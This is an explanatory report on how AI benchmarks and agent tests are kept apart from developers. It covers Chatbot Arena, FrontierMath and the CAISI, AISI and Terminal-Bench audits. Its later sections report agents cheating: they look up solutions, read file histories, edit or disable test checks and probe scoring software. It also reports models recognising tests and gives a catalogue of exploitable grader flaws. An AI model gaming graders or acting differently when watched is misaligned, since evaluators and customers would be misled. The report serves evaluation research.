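# Separating tests of AI agents from the developers who build them

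## What has to be kept apart, and why

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a company database. Companies test agents to learn how well they will work once customers depend on them, and buyers compare products by the scores. The developer (the company, team or AI agent that builds or tunes the system) usually wants a high score and can often get one without improving the agent. Evaluators, the people who design or run the test, therefore try to prevent the developer from accessing parts of it.

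### One agent, 100 tasks

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. An evaluator writes 100 tasks. In each, a second AI model plays a customer asking for a refund, and the agent has to look up the order, check it against the shop's refund policy, and then pay, refuse or pass the case to a person. The evaluation environment consists of the computers, files, tools, tasks and scoring code used for the test. Here it includes a copy of the order database with invented customers, so that no real money moves.

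The agent's language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, feeds it the customer's message, carries out the lookups and payments the text calls for, and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the harness and model as one thing under test. A developer can change the score by changing either.

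A grader then turns the agent's work into a score. It may be a program, a model or a person, and one task can have several graders. In the guide's example, a refund case much like this one, a program checks that the database shows a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and paid out no more than 100. A language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

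Researchers already use tests of this kind. In *τ-bench* (2024), which simulates customer service, the agent can reach the database only through its tools and never sees the instructions given to the simulated customer. Those instructions are written so that the shop's policy allows only one correct outcome. The grader compares the final state of the database with that outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. The retail part has 115 tasks, according to *Counsel* (2026), a dataset built partly on τ-bench.

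### What a score of 70 predicts

Suppose the refund agent gets 70 of its 100 tasks right. The shop treats these invented tasks as a sample of the thousands of customer requests it will receive next month. If the choice of tasks had no influence on how the agent was built, they are as good a sample as any other 100 of the same kind. The shop can then expect a success rate of about 70%, give or take nine points for chance, as long as real requests resemble the tasks. If the developer instead had the tasks beforehand and stored the right answer to each in a table, the agent would get all 100 right, but the shop could not use that score to predict how well it will handle next month's requests.

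Machine learning handles this by dividing the data. A model learns from training data. Validation data, also called development data, are for comparing versions and choosing settings. Test data are for the final measurement, and a test set is held-out if its cases played no part in building the system. The shop's developer might train on thousands of old conversations, use 200 practice requests to decide between two wordings of the agent's instructions, and leave the 100 tasks alone until the agent is finished. The practice requests need to be separate from the 100 tasks because choosing a wording also fits the agent to the data, and the wording that does better on the practice requests does so partly by luck. Course notes from the University of Cambridge advise using a development set whenever something might change after a first test, and ideally using the test data only once.

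Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, but researchers put them on the internet, and that this still worked rather well for a long time. When researchers re-ran well-known image classifiers on new data, the accuracy figures changed but the order of the models mostly held. That helps a researcher who wants to know which of two methods is better, but it is less useful to the shop, which needs to know whether a score of 70% is accurate. The older results also may not apply to today's models, because these train on huge crawls of the web and an evaluator cannot know what was in their training data.

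### Staff, training process, agent

Information can pass from the test into the system through the developer's staff, the training process or the agent itself, and a barrier that blocks one route may not block the others. Staff are the obvious route. An engineer who has read the tasks, or only seen the scores, makes different choices afterwards, perhaps without noticing.

Training can compromise a test without anyone intending it. If someone has posted the test online, a model trained on web text may learn it. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of 44 ways in which reported results go wrong, describes less obvious ways this can happen. A company may train on its users' conversations, some of which contain test questions that an evaluator typed in, or it may train a new model on the output of an older one that had itself trained on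 the test. Reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for successful attempts, adds a different risk. If the program has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it. The US standards agency NIST warned in late 2025 that models may carry such habits from training into an evaluation.

The agent counts as a separate party because it acts while the test is running. It may be able to search the web for answers, read files it was not meant to find, or edit the scoring code. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of file changes left over from earlier attempts. Most of the countermeasures NIST lists are routine, such as cutting or restricting internet access, deleting leftovers that give away solutions, restoring the files used in scoring before the grader runs, and adding checks the agent does not know about. NIST asks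 whether a solution defeats the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was cheating. For example, a refund agent that marks tickets "resolved" without answering the customer would distort the score either way.

### Four ways to spoil the score

One way is for the test's content to leak. An engineer reads task 37, in which a customer has lost the receipt for a broken kettle, and adds a rule about kettles without receipts to the agent's instructions. Contamination is the general name for test questions, answers or close variants reaching the system before or during the test, and its effect can be large. Leech and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, whose score on a set of programming problems rose from 74.4% to 89.0% after a single exposure to the test. They collected such cases to show what can happen and do not estimate how common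 contamination is.

Keeping content secret is harder with AI than with school exams, where pupils forget most of the questions. A commercial model usually runs on its developer's computers, so the evaluator has to send the full text of every question there, and the developer can store it (Truong, Wang and colleagues, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*). The strict solution is sequestered data, meaning held-out cases that someone else stores and controls, so that the developer has no access to them. NIST announced a programme based on this principle in July 2026, initially for models that handle images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). But storing the questions elsewhere does not keep them secret if they are still sent to the developer's machines on the day of the test.

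A developer who never sees the test tasks can still learn from the scores. The refund team gets back "70", rewrites the agent's instructions, gets "73", keeps the change, and continues like this for a month. This is adaptive reuse, which means testing repeatedly on the same cases and changing the system in response to each score. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026) did this deliberately with ten planning puzzles and one model, GPT-4.1, rewording the instructions until the model solved 80% of the puzzles, then rewording them in the other direction until it solved 30%. The 80% version told the model to imagine narrating a story, while the 30% version was a sober request for step-by-step planning. A reader shown both could hardly guess which scored higher. Because the experiment used only ten puzzles and was meant to produce a gap, it shows how far wording can move a score, not how far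 it usually does.

How much harm this does in ordinary use is less settled. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* showed that repeated adaptive use of a held-out set can easily fit a system to that set. But Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) found little sign of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle contests, where contestants had tested repeatedly on one set before a final ranking on another. The usual precaution is a submission limit, a cap on how often a developer may have a system scored.

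Developers can inflate a score by choosing which result to publish, even if they have learned nothing about the tasks. The refund developer submits eight versions of the agent and announces the best result. If all eight truly succeed 70% of the time, the best will on average score 76 or 77 out of 100, by luck alone. This is called selective reporting, and keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent it. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest. It helps if someone other than the developer keeps a record of every attempt.

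Finally, the system may detect that it is being tested. For example, the refund agent might detect that every test customer opened an account on the same day, and follow the policy strictly only with those customers. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar in emissions tests. Keeping the tasks secret does not help much here either, since an unseen task can still look like a test.

Language models are fairly good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave twelve models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one was between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each company's range, the newest model did best. The researchers treat a model's score as an upper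 limit on what it would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, treats recognising a test and acting on the recognition as separate abilities, and reports one study's finding that when models say they are being tested, it makes little difference to their behaviour. Even so, the same review mentions an evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment, roughly whether it behaves as its makers intend, because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A model that recognises a test may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

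### Tests for building and tests for release

So far the refund test has measured ability, and its result is a number. The shop may also want to decide whether an agent can go live. It could require the agent to get at least 95 of the 100 tasks right and never pay out more than 100 without a person's approval. Checking before release whether a product meets a stated requirement is called conformance testing, and its result is yes or no.

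Because the passing line is fixed, a developer whose agent scores 93 has a great deal to gain from two more points, even spurious ones that would harm the shop and its customers. Someone also has to define the requirement exactly. In Anthropic's arithmetic, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts gets three in a row right only about 42% of the time, so whether it "handles refunds correctly" depends on which figure the rule means. Requirements like these need to be public so that people can build to them and argue with them, but the tasks need not be. Truong and colleagues recommend this division for AI tests in general, with the purpose, methods and validity studies public and the questions and answer keys private.

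Developers still need their own tests that they can run as often as they like. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. It distinguishes tests of things the agent cannot yet do, where a low score shows the team what to work on, from regression tests, which the agent should pass nearly every time, so a failure suggests that a change has broken something. A regression test resembles a release test because the agent is expected to pass, but a pass is weak evidence for anyone else because the developer owns the test, reads it and tunes the agent against it.

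Free access also lets developers catch faults in the test. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. One of the company's researchers found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results no one could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. If the test had been sequestered, the developer would have seen only the 42% score. A refund team with a sequestered test and no practice tasks would have little choice but to use the release test to find its mistakes, and each query would make an eventual pass slightly weaker evidence.

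## Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath: tests that developers could try in private or help to own

Chatbot Arena is the leaderboard on which Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4. Anyone can type a question on its website. Two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The project started in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, and journalists, researchers and AI companies soon gave its ranking great weight. Because users keep asking new questions, there is no fixed set of tasks that could leak, and developers cannot store the answers in advance. But a developer can enter several variants before a release, learn how each one did, and have only the released one ranked.

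### From votes to scores

The Arena rates models with the Bradley–Terry method, which dates from 1952 and is also used to rate players in games and sport, because counting wins would favour a model that met weak opponents. Each model *i* gets a strength π_i, and the chance that it beats model *j* is π_i / (π_i + π_j), so a model three times as strong as its opponent should win 75% of the votes. The operators look for the strengths that best fit all the votes. Two models can be compared without ever meeting, as long as a chain of other matches connects them. The operators then convert the strengths to points on a scale like the one in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

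The method assumes that the votes counted for each model are a fair sample of how it performs. A developer who tests many variants and publishes the luckiest one breaks that assumption.

### Who gets the votes and the questions

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after noticing that users saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

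To find private variants listed under code names, the researchers collected about 5,800 matches between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten, the start-up Reka had one, and university labs had none. Cohere had four, which the researchers had entered for their own experiments.

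Private testing also gives developers data, since users' questions go to the developer's own servers. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask the Arena for at most 20% of the data on its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. Part of the difference arose because the Arena showed some models more often than others. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of all matches, but Reka's models never passed 3.3%. Cohere also raised the share of questions it collected from 5.9% to 19.4% by entering three variants instead of one.

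The questions are useful because users repeat them, and 7.3% of those asked in December 2024 were asked again word for word in January 2025. To see what a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training data from the Arena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge and a small Llama model as opponent. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the paper's much-quoted gain of 112%. On MMLU, a general test of multiple-choice exam questions, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data brought no improvement.

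The operators, then called LMArena, correctly objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes, so the 112% is not a gain on the Arena. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard results correlate at 98.6% with voters' rankings, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena questions. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a small model can get much better at Arena-style questions without getting better at anything else. "Limited" also understates the amount of Arena data in a training mix that is 70% Arena data. Nobody outside the large companies knows how much their models would gain.

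LMArena also disputes the figures on open models, putting their share at 40.9% and accusing the researchers of leaving out models like Llama. Most of the disagreement comes from how the models are categorized. Singh and colleagues count 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together. LMArena says it deliberately shows the best models in more matches, whoever makes them, because users prefer them.

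### The best of 27

Every Arena score has a standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the one that endless voting would produce. Between evenly matched models, each vote is roughly a coin toss, and it takes about 1,200 votes to bring the standard error down to 10 points. Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,300 and a standard error of 10. About two thirds of the measured scores will fall between 1,290 and 1,310, but the highest will on average be about 1,320, two standard errors above the true score. The expected excess is about 6 points with two variants, 15 with ten, and 22 with fifty.

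Singh and colleagues tried this on the Arena by entering one model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the effect but reported it inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

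LMArena fairly objects that the 100-point figure is unrelated to the Arena, because it depends on a spread between variants that the researchers chose themselves. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which is close to the result of the arithmetic above. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would on average score 14 points too high, or somewhat less if many votes are ties. An 11-point error is far smaller than 100, but it can still move a model up two or three places where four models are within 17 points of each other.

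LMArena adds that the intervals around the two copies' scores overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can enter several times and keep the best result benefits from noise. The leaderboard would still have shown the higher score, even though neither copy was better.

Choosing among variants can also pick out a better model, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help with this. The more the variants truly differ, the more of the gain is real. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the measurement error, the best of 27 will score about 28 points above the average variant, and half of that lead is real and half is luck. If the true scores vary by 20 points, the lead grows to about 45, of which 36 are real and 9 are luck. But the improvement is in what Arena voters like, and Simon Willison, a programmer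 who writes about language models, notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that they tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. He also found that LMArena's first reactions did not address the practice of picking the best of many variants and leaving the other scores unpublished.

LMArena's remaining defence is that fresh votes remove the error, but they do so gradually. If the original 1,200 votes stay in the count, another 1,200 cut a 20-point error to about 10, and cutting it to 2 takes nearly 11,000. In its reply LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. After those 2,000 votes, about 7 of the 20 points would remain. A developer with ten variants, who can expect an error of 15 points, would get no label. The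 error is also largest on the day of release, when the score gets the most attention.

LMArena also denies that large companies had privileged access. It says that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that since January 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including image models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It rejects the charge that its policy was unstated, because LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the Arena, had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024. Those rules were public, but LMArena said in the same reply that it would in future "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old text had not made this clear. The statement later appeared in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. LMArena did not explain how it divides scarce capacity. No university labs took part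 in the private tests, which fits the suspicion that some developers did not know about the option, though such labs may also have had fewer variants to test.

### The Llama 4 that voters saw

With Llama 4, Meta went beyond choosing its best variant and released a different model from the one that had earned the score. An experimental version came second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users took it for the public release. When they got the public version, they missed having the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its matches and added the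 downloadable version to the Arena. Until that version had received votes, people choosing a model to download had no Arena score for it.

The operators, who now call themselves Arena, have since closed this gap. Under rules last updated on 30 April 2026, Arena requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it has been retested. The developer must also release the model within two weeks of the score being published and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days.

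Arena still lets developers test several variants privately before release, subject to the system's constraints, according to an undated version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Each variant stays on the site under its own code name until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. Arena then tells the developer the result in private and removes the variant. If the developer later releases that model, Arena treats its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes.

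At 1,000 votes the standard error is still about 11 points, so picking the best of 27 variants would inflate a score by nearly as much as before. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently, including those of private variants, and for a public limit of perhaps three variants at a time per developer. Willison wanted each top score to have a footnote giving the number of variants tested and their results. With that information, readers could at least estimate how much of a score was due to luck.

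### FrontierMath: one developer had the answers

A program checks each answer on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, so scores do not depend on voters' tastes. Professional mathematicians wrote several hundred original problems for it, the hardest of which take an expert days or weeks. The research institute Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, has published only a handful of the problems. One company had most of them, although the press reported that keeping them private stopped AI companies from training on them.

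In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of the FrontierMath problems, when most rivals solved around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. On the same day Epoch AI publicly thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. Some weeks later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

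Epoch AI had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about it. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email about the problems, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called the secrecy a mistake and said the institute should have negotiated harder.

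Besiroglu also wrote that there was "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. Several readers replied that the agreement did not address the main risk, adaptive reuse, because OpenAI could still score each new model version on the problems without training on them. One contributing mathematician doubted that even a written promise would help, because outsiders could hardly check it and companies often train on data without noticing. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o3.

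Epoch AI's safeguard was the held-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Besiroglu described the set as existing, while Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the institute was still developing it and could not vouch for the 25% score until it had done its own test. Glazer believed the score was legitimate. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messaging about the set muddled.

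*OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The gap between this and OpenAI's claimed 25% has simpler explanations than OpenAI having tuned o3 to the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* points out that OpenAI ran its own test without Epoch AI's involvement, and may have used a stronger harness, more computing time or a different selection of problems (an earlier set of 180, where Epoch AI used 290). OpenAI itself said that it had tuned the released o3 for speed, so, as with Llama 4, the headline score did not quite apply to the released product.

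### Comparing seen and unseen problems

A held-out set lets evaluators look for an advantage without trusting anyone's promise. If OpenAI's staff or training process had used the problems it could see, its models should do better on those than on equally hard problems it could not see, and the gap is an estimate of the advantage. This works only if the two sets are equally hard. One way to check is to give both to models from other companies, which have seen neither. If those models show the same gap, it comes from a difference in difficulty.

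Epoch AI has published the split for three OpenAI models, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tiers 1 to 3 contain the original problems, and Tier 4 contains 50 harder ones added later. The counts below exclude the few published problems.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI held them back |
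|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI correctly concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's result showed "no evidence of over-fitting". But the held-out problems are probably easier, because if both groups were equally hard, a split as uneven as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Easier held-out problems could hide a modest advantage on the problems OpenAI had seen. A comparison with other companies' models would help to settle this, but Epoch AI did not include one in these posts.

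On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro has a 10-point gap in the direction an advantage would produce. Epoch AI notes that the gap is not statistically significant, and one this large would occur by chance about one time in five. But with only 53 held-out problems, a gap would have to reach about 15 points to be significant. The test could therefore detect a model that had memorised the solutions, but it would often miss one that had gained five or ten points from careful tuning.

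In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI withheld only 53 solutions from OpenAI, which has the text of all 290 unpublished problems and could in principle hire mathematicians to work out the missing solutions. In Tier 4, Epoch AI kept both the text and the solutions of 20 problems. Even these problems have to reach OpenAI's computers when one of its models attempts them, and for GPT-5.2 Pro Epoch AI entered them by hand on the ChatGPT website. Epoch AI could keep the problems off the developer's computers when it tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it ran on another company's servers for data security. It has no such option with closed models, short of secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected parts of a computer that even its operator cannot read.

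All four comparisons use the first version of the benchmark, which contained many errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the faulty problems were spread unevenly between the seen and held-out groups, they may have created some of the gaps in the table or hidden others.

The corrected version of FrontierMath offers a cruder check. Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, took the lead on it without OpenAI's exclusive access to the problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 75% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Access to the problems is therefore unlikely to decide which model comes first, although GPT-5.5's score could still be a few points too high.

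Epoch AI has set different terms for a newer collection, described in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Mathematicians have not yet solved the questions in it, so there are no solutions to hand over to a sponsor. Epoch AI charges for the programs that check proposed solutions, and commits to granting access to them "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity".

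## What audits of AI agent benchmarks found

Epoch AI could protect FrontierMath mainly by controlling who received the problems and solutions. A benchmark for agents also needs protection from the agent being tested. Evaluators usually keep a transcript of everything the agent wrote and did so they can check how it earned its score. Between late 2025 and September 2026, several groups searched transcripts for shortcuts, and another group looked for weaknesses in the benchmarks.

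### Shortcuts that worked

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, reviewed transcripts of its own earlier tests. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, sorts the shortcuts CAISI found into two categories. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the solution, such as a published answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring to get a high score without doing the task as intended. For the refund agent, finding a file that lists the correct outcome for each customer would be solution contamination, and marking tickets "resolved" without answering anyone would be grader gaming.

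*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI used several language models to review transcripts because there were too many to read by hand. Each model received the transcript, the official score, the intended solution and a list of shortcuts known for that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It then rated its confidence in each suspected case of cheating from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every one in which the shortcut had worked.

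| Benchmark | Task | Shortcut | Category | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret text by hacking a practice system | Looking up published solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | Looking up a later version with the bug already fixed | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | The same | Disabling a check in the code to pass the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
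| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Attack a server through one specified flaw | Causing the required effect in another way | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed cases. They are also averages over models that behaved quite differently. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each tried 498 tasks once. CAISI found two successful lookups, both by OpenAI's o3, and five cases of grader gaming, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. Those five cases are 0.2% of all runs but account for one percentage point of o4-mini's score. On CVE-Bench, the problem lay more in the tasks, since a few of the 15 had loopholes that several models found independently.

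Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one Cybench comparison tried at least once to guess the secret text, some in most of their attempts, but none succeeded. All five models on SWE-bench Verified edited the test code on at least one task, but the scoring system restores those files before grading, so the edits had no effect. Without that step, the success rate in the table would probably have been higher.

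### How often agents try

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. In the tests, a model has to hack into a simulated computer system to find a hidden text. AISI defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside a task's scope or breaks one of its rules. A language model labelled whole runs and individual actions. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had already identified, but still treats its counts as lower bounds.

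The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts by all five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models searched the web for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for answers. Staff at the institute (AISI) read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and to the best of their knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results. The rates therefore show how often AISI's safeguards were needed, but are little evidence of errors in its published scores.

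AISI's 14% counts attempts to cheat and CAISI's 0.3% counts successes, so the two figures don't show that cheating has risen sharply. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because it also used Cybench. It tested 22 models, with web search, on 23 tasks of medium difficulty. When the models had no instruction about cheating, 78 of their 210 passes (37%) involved it. Those 78 passes were 15% of all runs, about fifty times CAISI's figure on a similar count. The Meerkat audit, a 2026 search through large collections of agent transcripts, had found cheating in 3.4% of successful Cybench runs and implicated four models.

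The newer models and the search tools probably explain much of the difference. In CAISI's data, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the most capable models it tested, had succeeded by looking up solutions. The lack of a rule against looking up solutions is a less likely explanation, because CAISI had not forbidden it for Cybench either.

Kouremetis and colleagues also repeated the test with two sets of instructions. The first told the models to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the solution. The second added a list of prohibited actions and a warning that any of them meant automatic failure. The share of runs with an attempt to cheat fell from 33.0% in the original test to 18.6% with the first set and 8.5% with the second. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the stricter instructions.

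The researchers conclude that cheating inflated some scores up to fivefold, but their own data suggest that this is too high. The fivefold figure comes from GPT-5.4, which passed ten tasks without any instruction against cheating, but only two of them cleanly. With the milder instruction it passed nine cleanly, so it could do most of the work without cheating. Across all models, the pass rate without any instruction was 41.5%, or 26.1% counting only clean passes. Under the strictest instruction, the clean pass rate was 34.4%. If that is the best estimate of what the models could do honestly, cheating added about 7 points to the average score, not the 15 that the researchers report. Each model had only one try per task and instruction, so the figures for single models are rough.

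In coding tests, copying can make a larger difference. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks for the company Scale AI. They recorded a violation only if the transcript showed that the agent used a shortcut, that it did so knowingly, and that the shortcut was linked to the score. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks, the share of passed tasks with a violation was 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 73% for its later Fable 5, and 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the share rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. In many cases, the agent had found the reference solution in the history of file changes.

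Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13, so much of Fable 5's score depended on cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on 71 tasks, but GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than Sol, so it could evidently do most of those 71 itself. Luo and colleagues did not give all the models the same access to file histories or the internet, so some of the drop in cheating may come from fewer opportunities. Still, the figures fit AISI's observation that more capable models did not consistently cheat more, which it attributes partly to differences in training.

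### Answers that came with the harness

In all these cases the model took the shortcut, but a developer can also supply the answers through the harness, and the model may then just follow the material it receives. The Meerkat researchers reported this in the top three entries on Terminal-Bench 2, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, and said that it is not always intentional. Searching many transcripts together helps detect it, because a hint from the harness can look like ordinary instructions in one transcript and seem suspicious only when similar hints appear in dozens of tasks.

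Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* makes the same distinction. It uses "reward hacking" for cases where a model exploits a loophole, and "cheating" for cases where the submitter alters the benchmark to gain an advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks. An agent loses its score on any attempt that involves reward hacking, and the team removes the whole entry if the submitter cheated.

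The team's examples show why intention is hard to judge. One agent, OB-1, carried encrypted solutions inside its program, and its developer later apologised publicly. Another, Pilot, uploaded the test files for each task while setting itself up. Its developer, QuantFlow, called this an accidental leftover from internal testing. The team removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit. A third agent, ForgeCode, starts by writing itself a file of instructions. In several runs, it fetched the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The team scored those runs as zero and left the entry in place. The developer had designed the agent to write the file, but the agent had put the solution in it, so either of the team's two terms could apply.

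All of these scores are equally misleading to someone choosing an agent, but the evaluator needs different defences. Cutting off internet access would have stopped ForgeCode's lookups but not OB-1, which came with the solutions. Any developer can build in the solutions as long as the tasks and solutions are public, so only tasks kept secret from developers prevent this.

Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passing run, and an AI judge examines them all. Submitters can challenge its findings. The team also plans to publish the judge so that developers can check their entries before submitting them. That is fair to honest developers, who could otherwise lose a place over an accident, but a dishonest developer could adjust an entry until the judge no longer flags it.

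### Attacking the benchmark before the agents do

In May 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues presented BenchJack in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* The system uses an AI coding agent to look for shortcuts in a benchmark's code before models find them. The coding agent works out how the benchmark runs tasks and calculates scores, searches for known types of flaw, and then tries to build an attack that gets the highest score without solving any task. The attack must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

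The researchers identified eight types of flaw from past incidents. An agent may share a computer with the grader, have access to the answers, or hold more permissions than the task needs. A grader may run code that the agent supplied, accept results that the agent could have altered, or match text so loosely that wrong answers pass. The scoring logic may have gaps, and a language model used as a judge may follow instructions hidden in the agent's answer.

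BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and produced a working attack on each benchmark. Nine of the attacks got near-perfect scores. Most of the flaws were minor, but the ones that opened almost every task to attack were usually mistakes in the basic design. A shared computer was a main flaw in four benchmarks, and so was a grader that accepted results the agent could alter.

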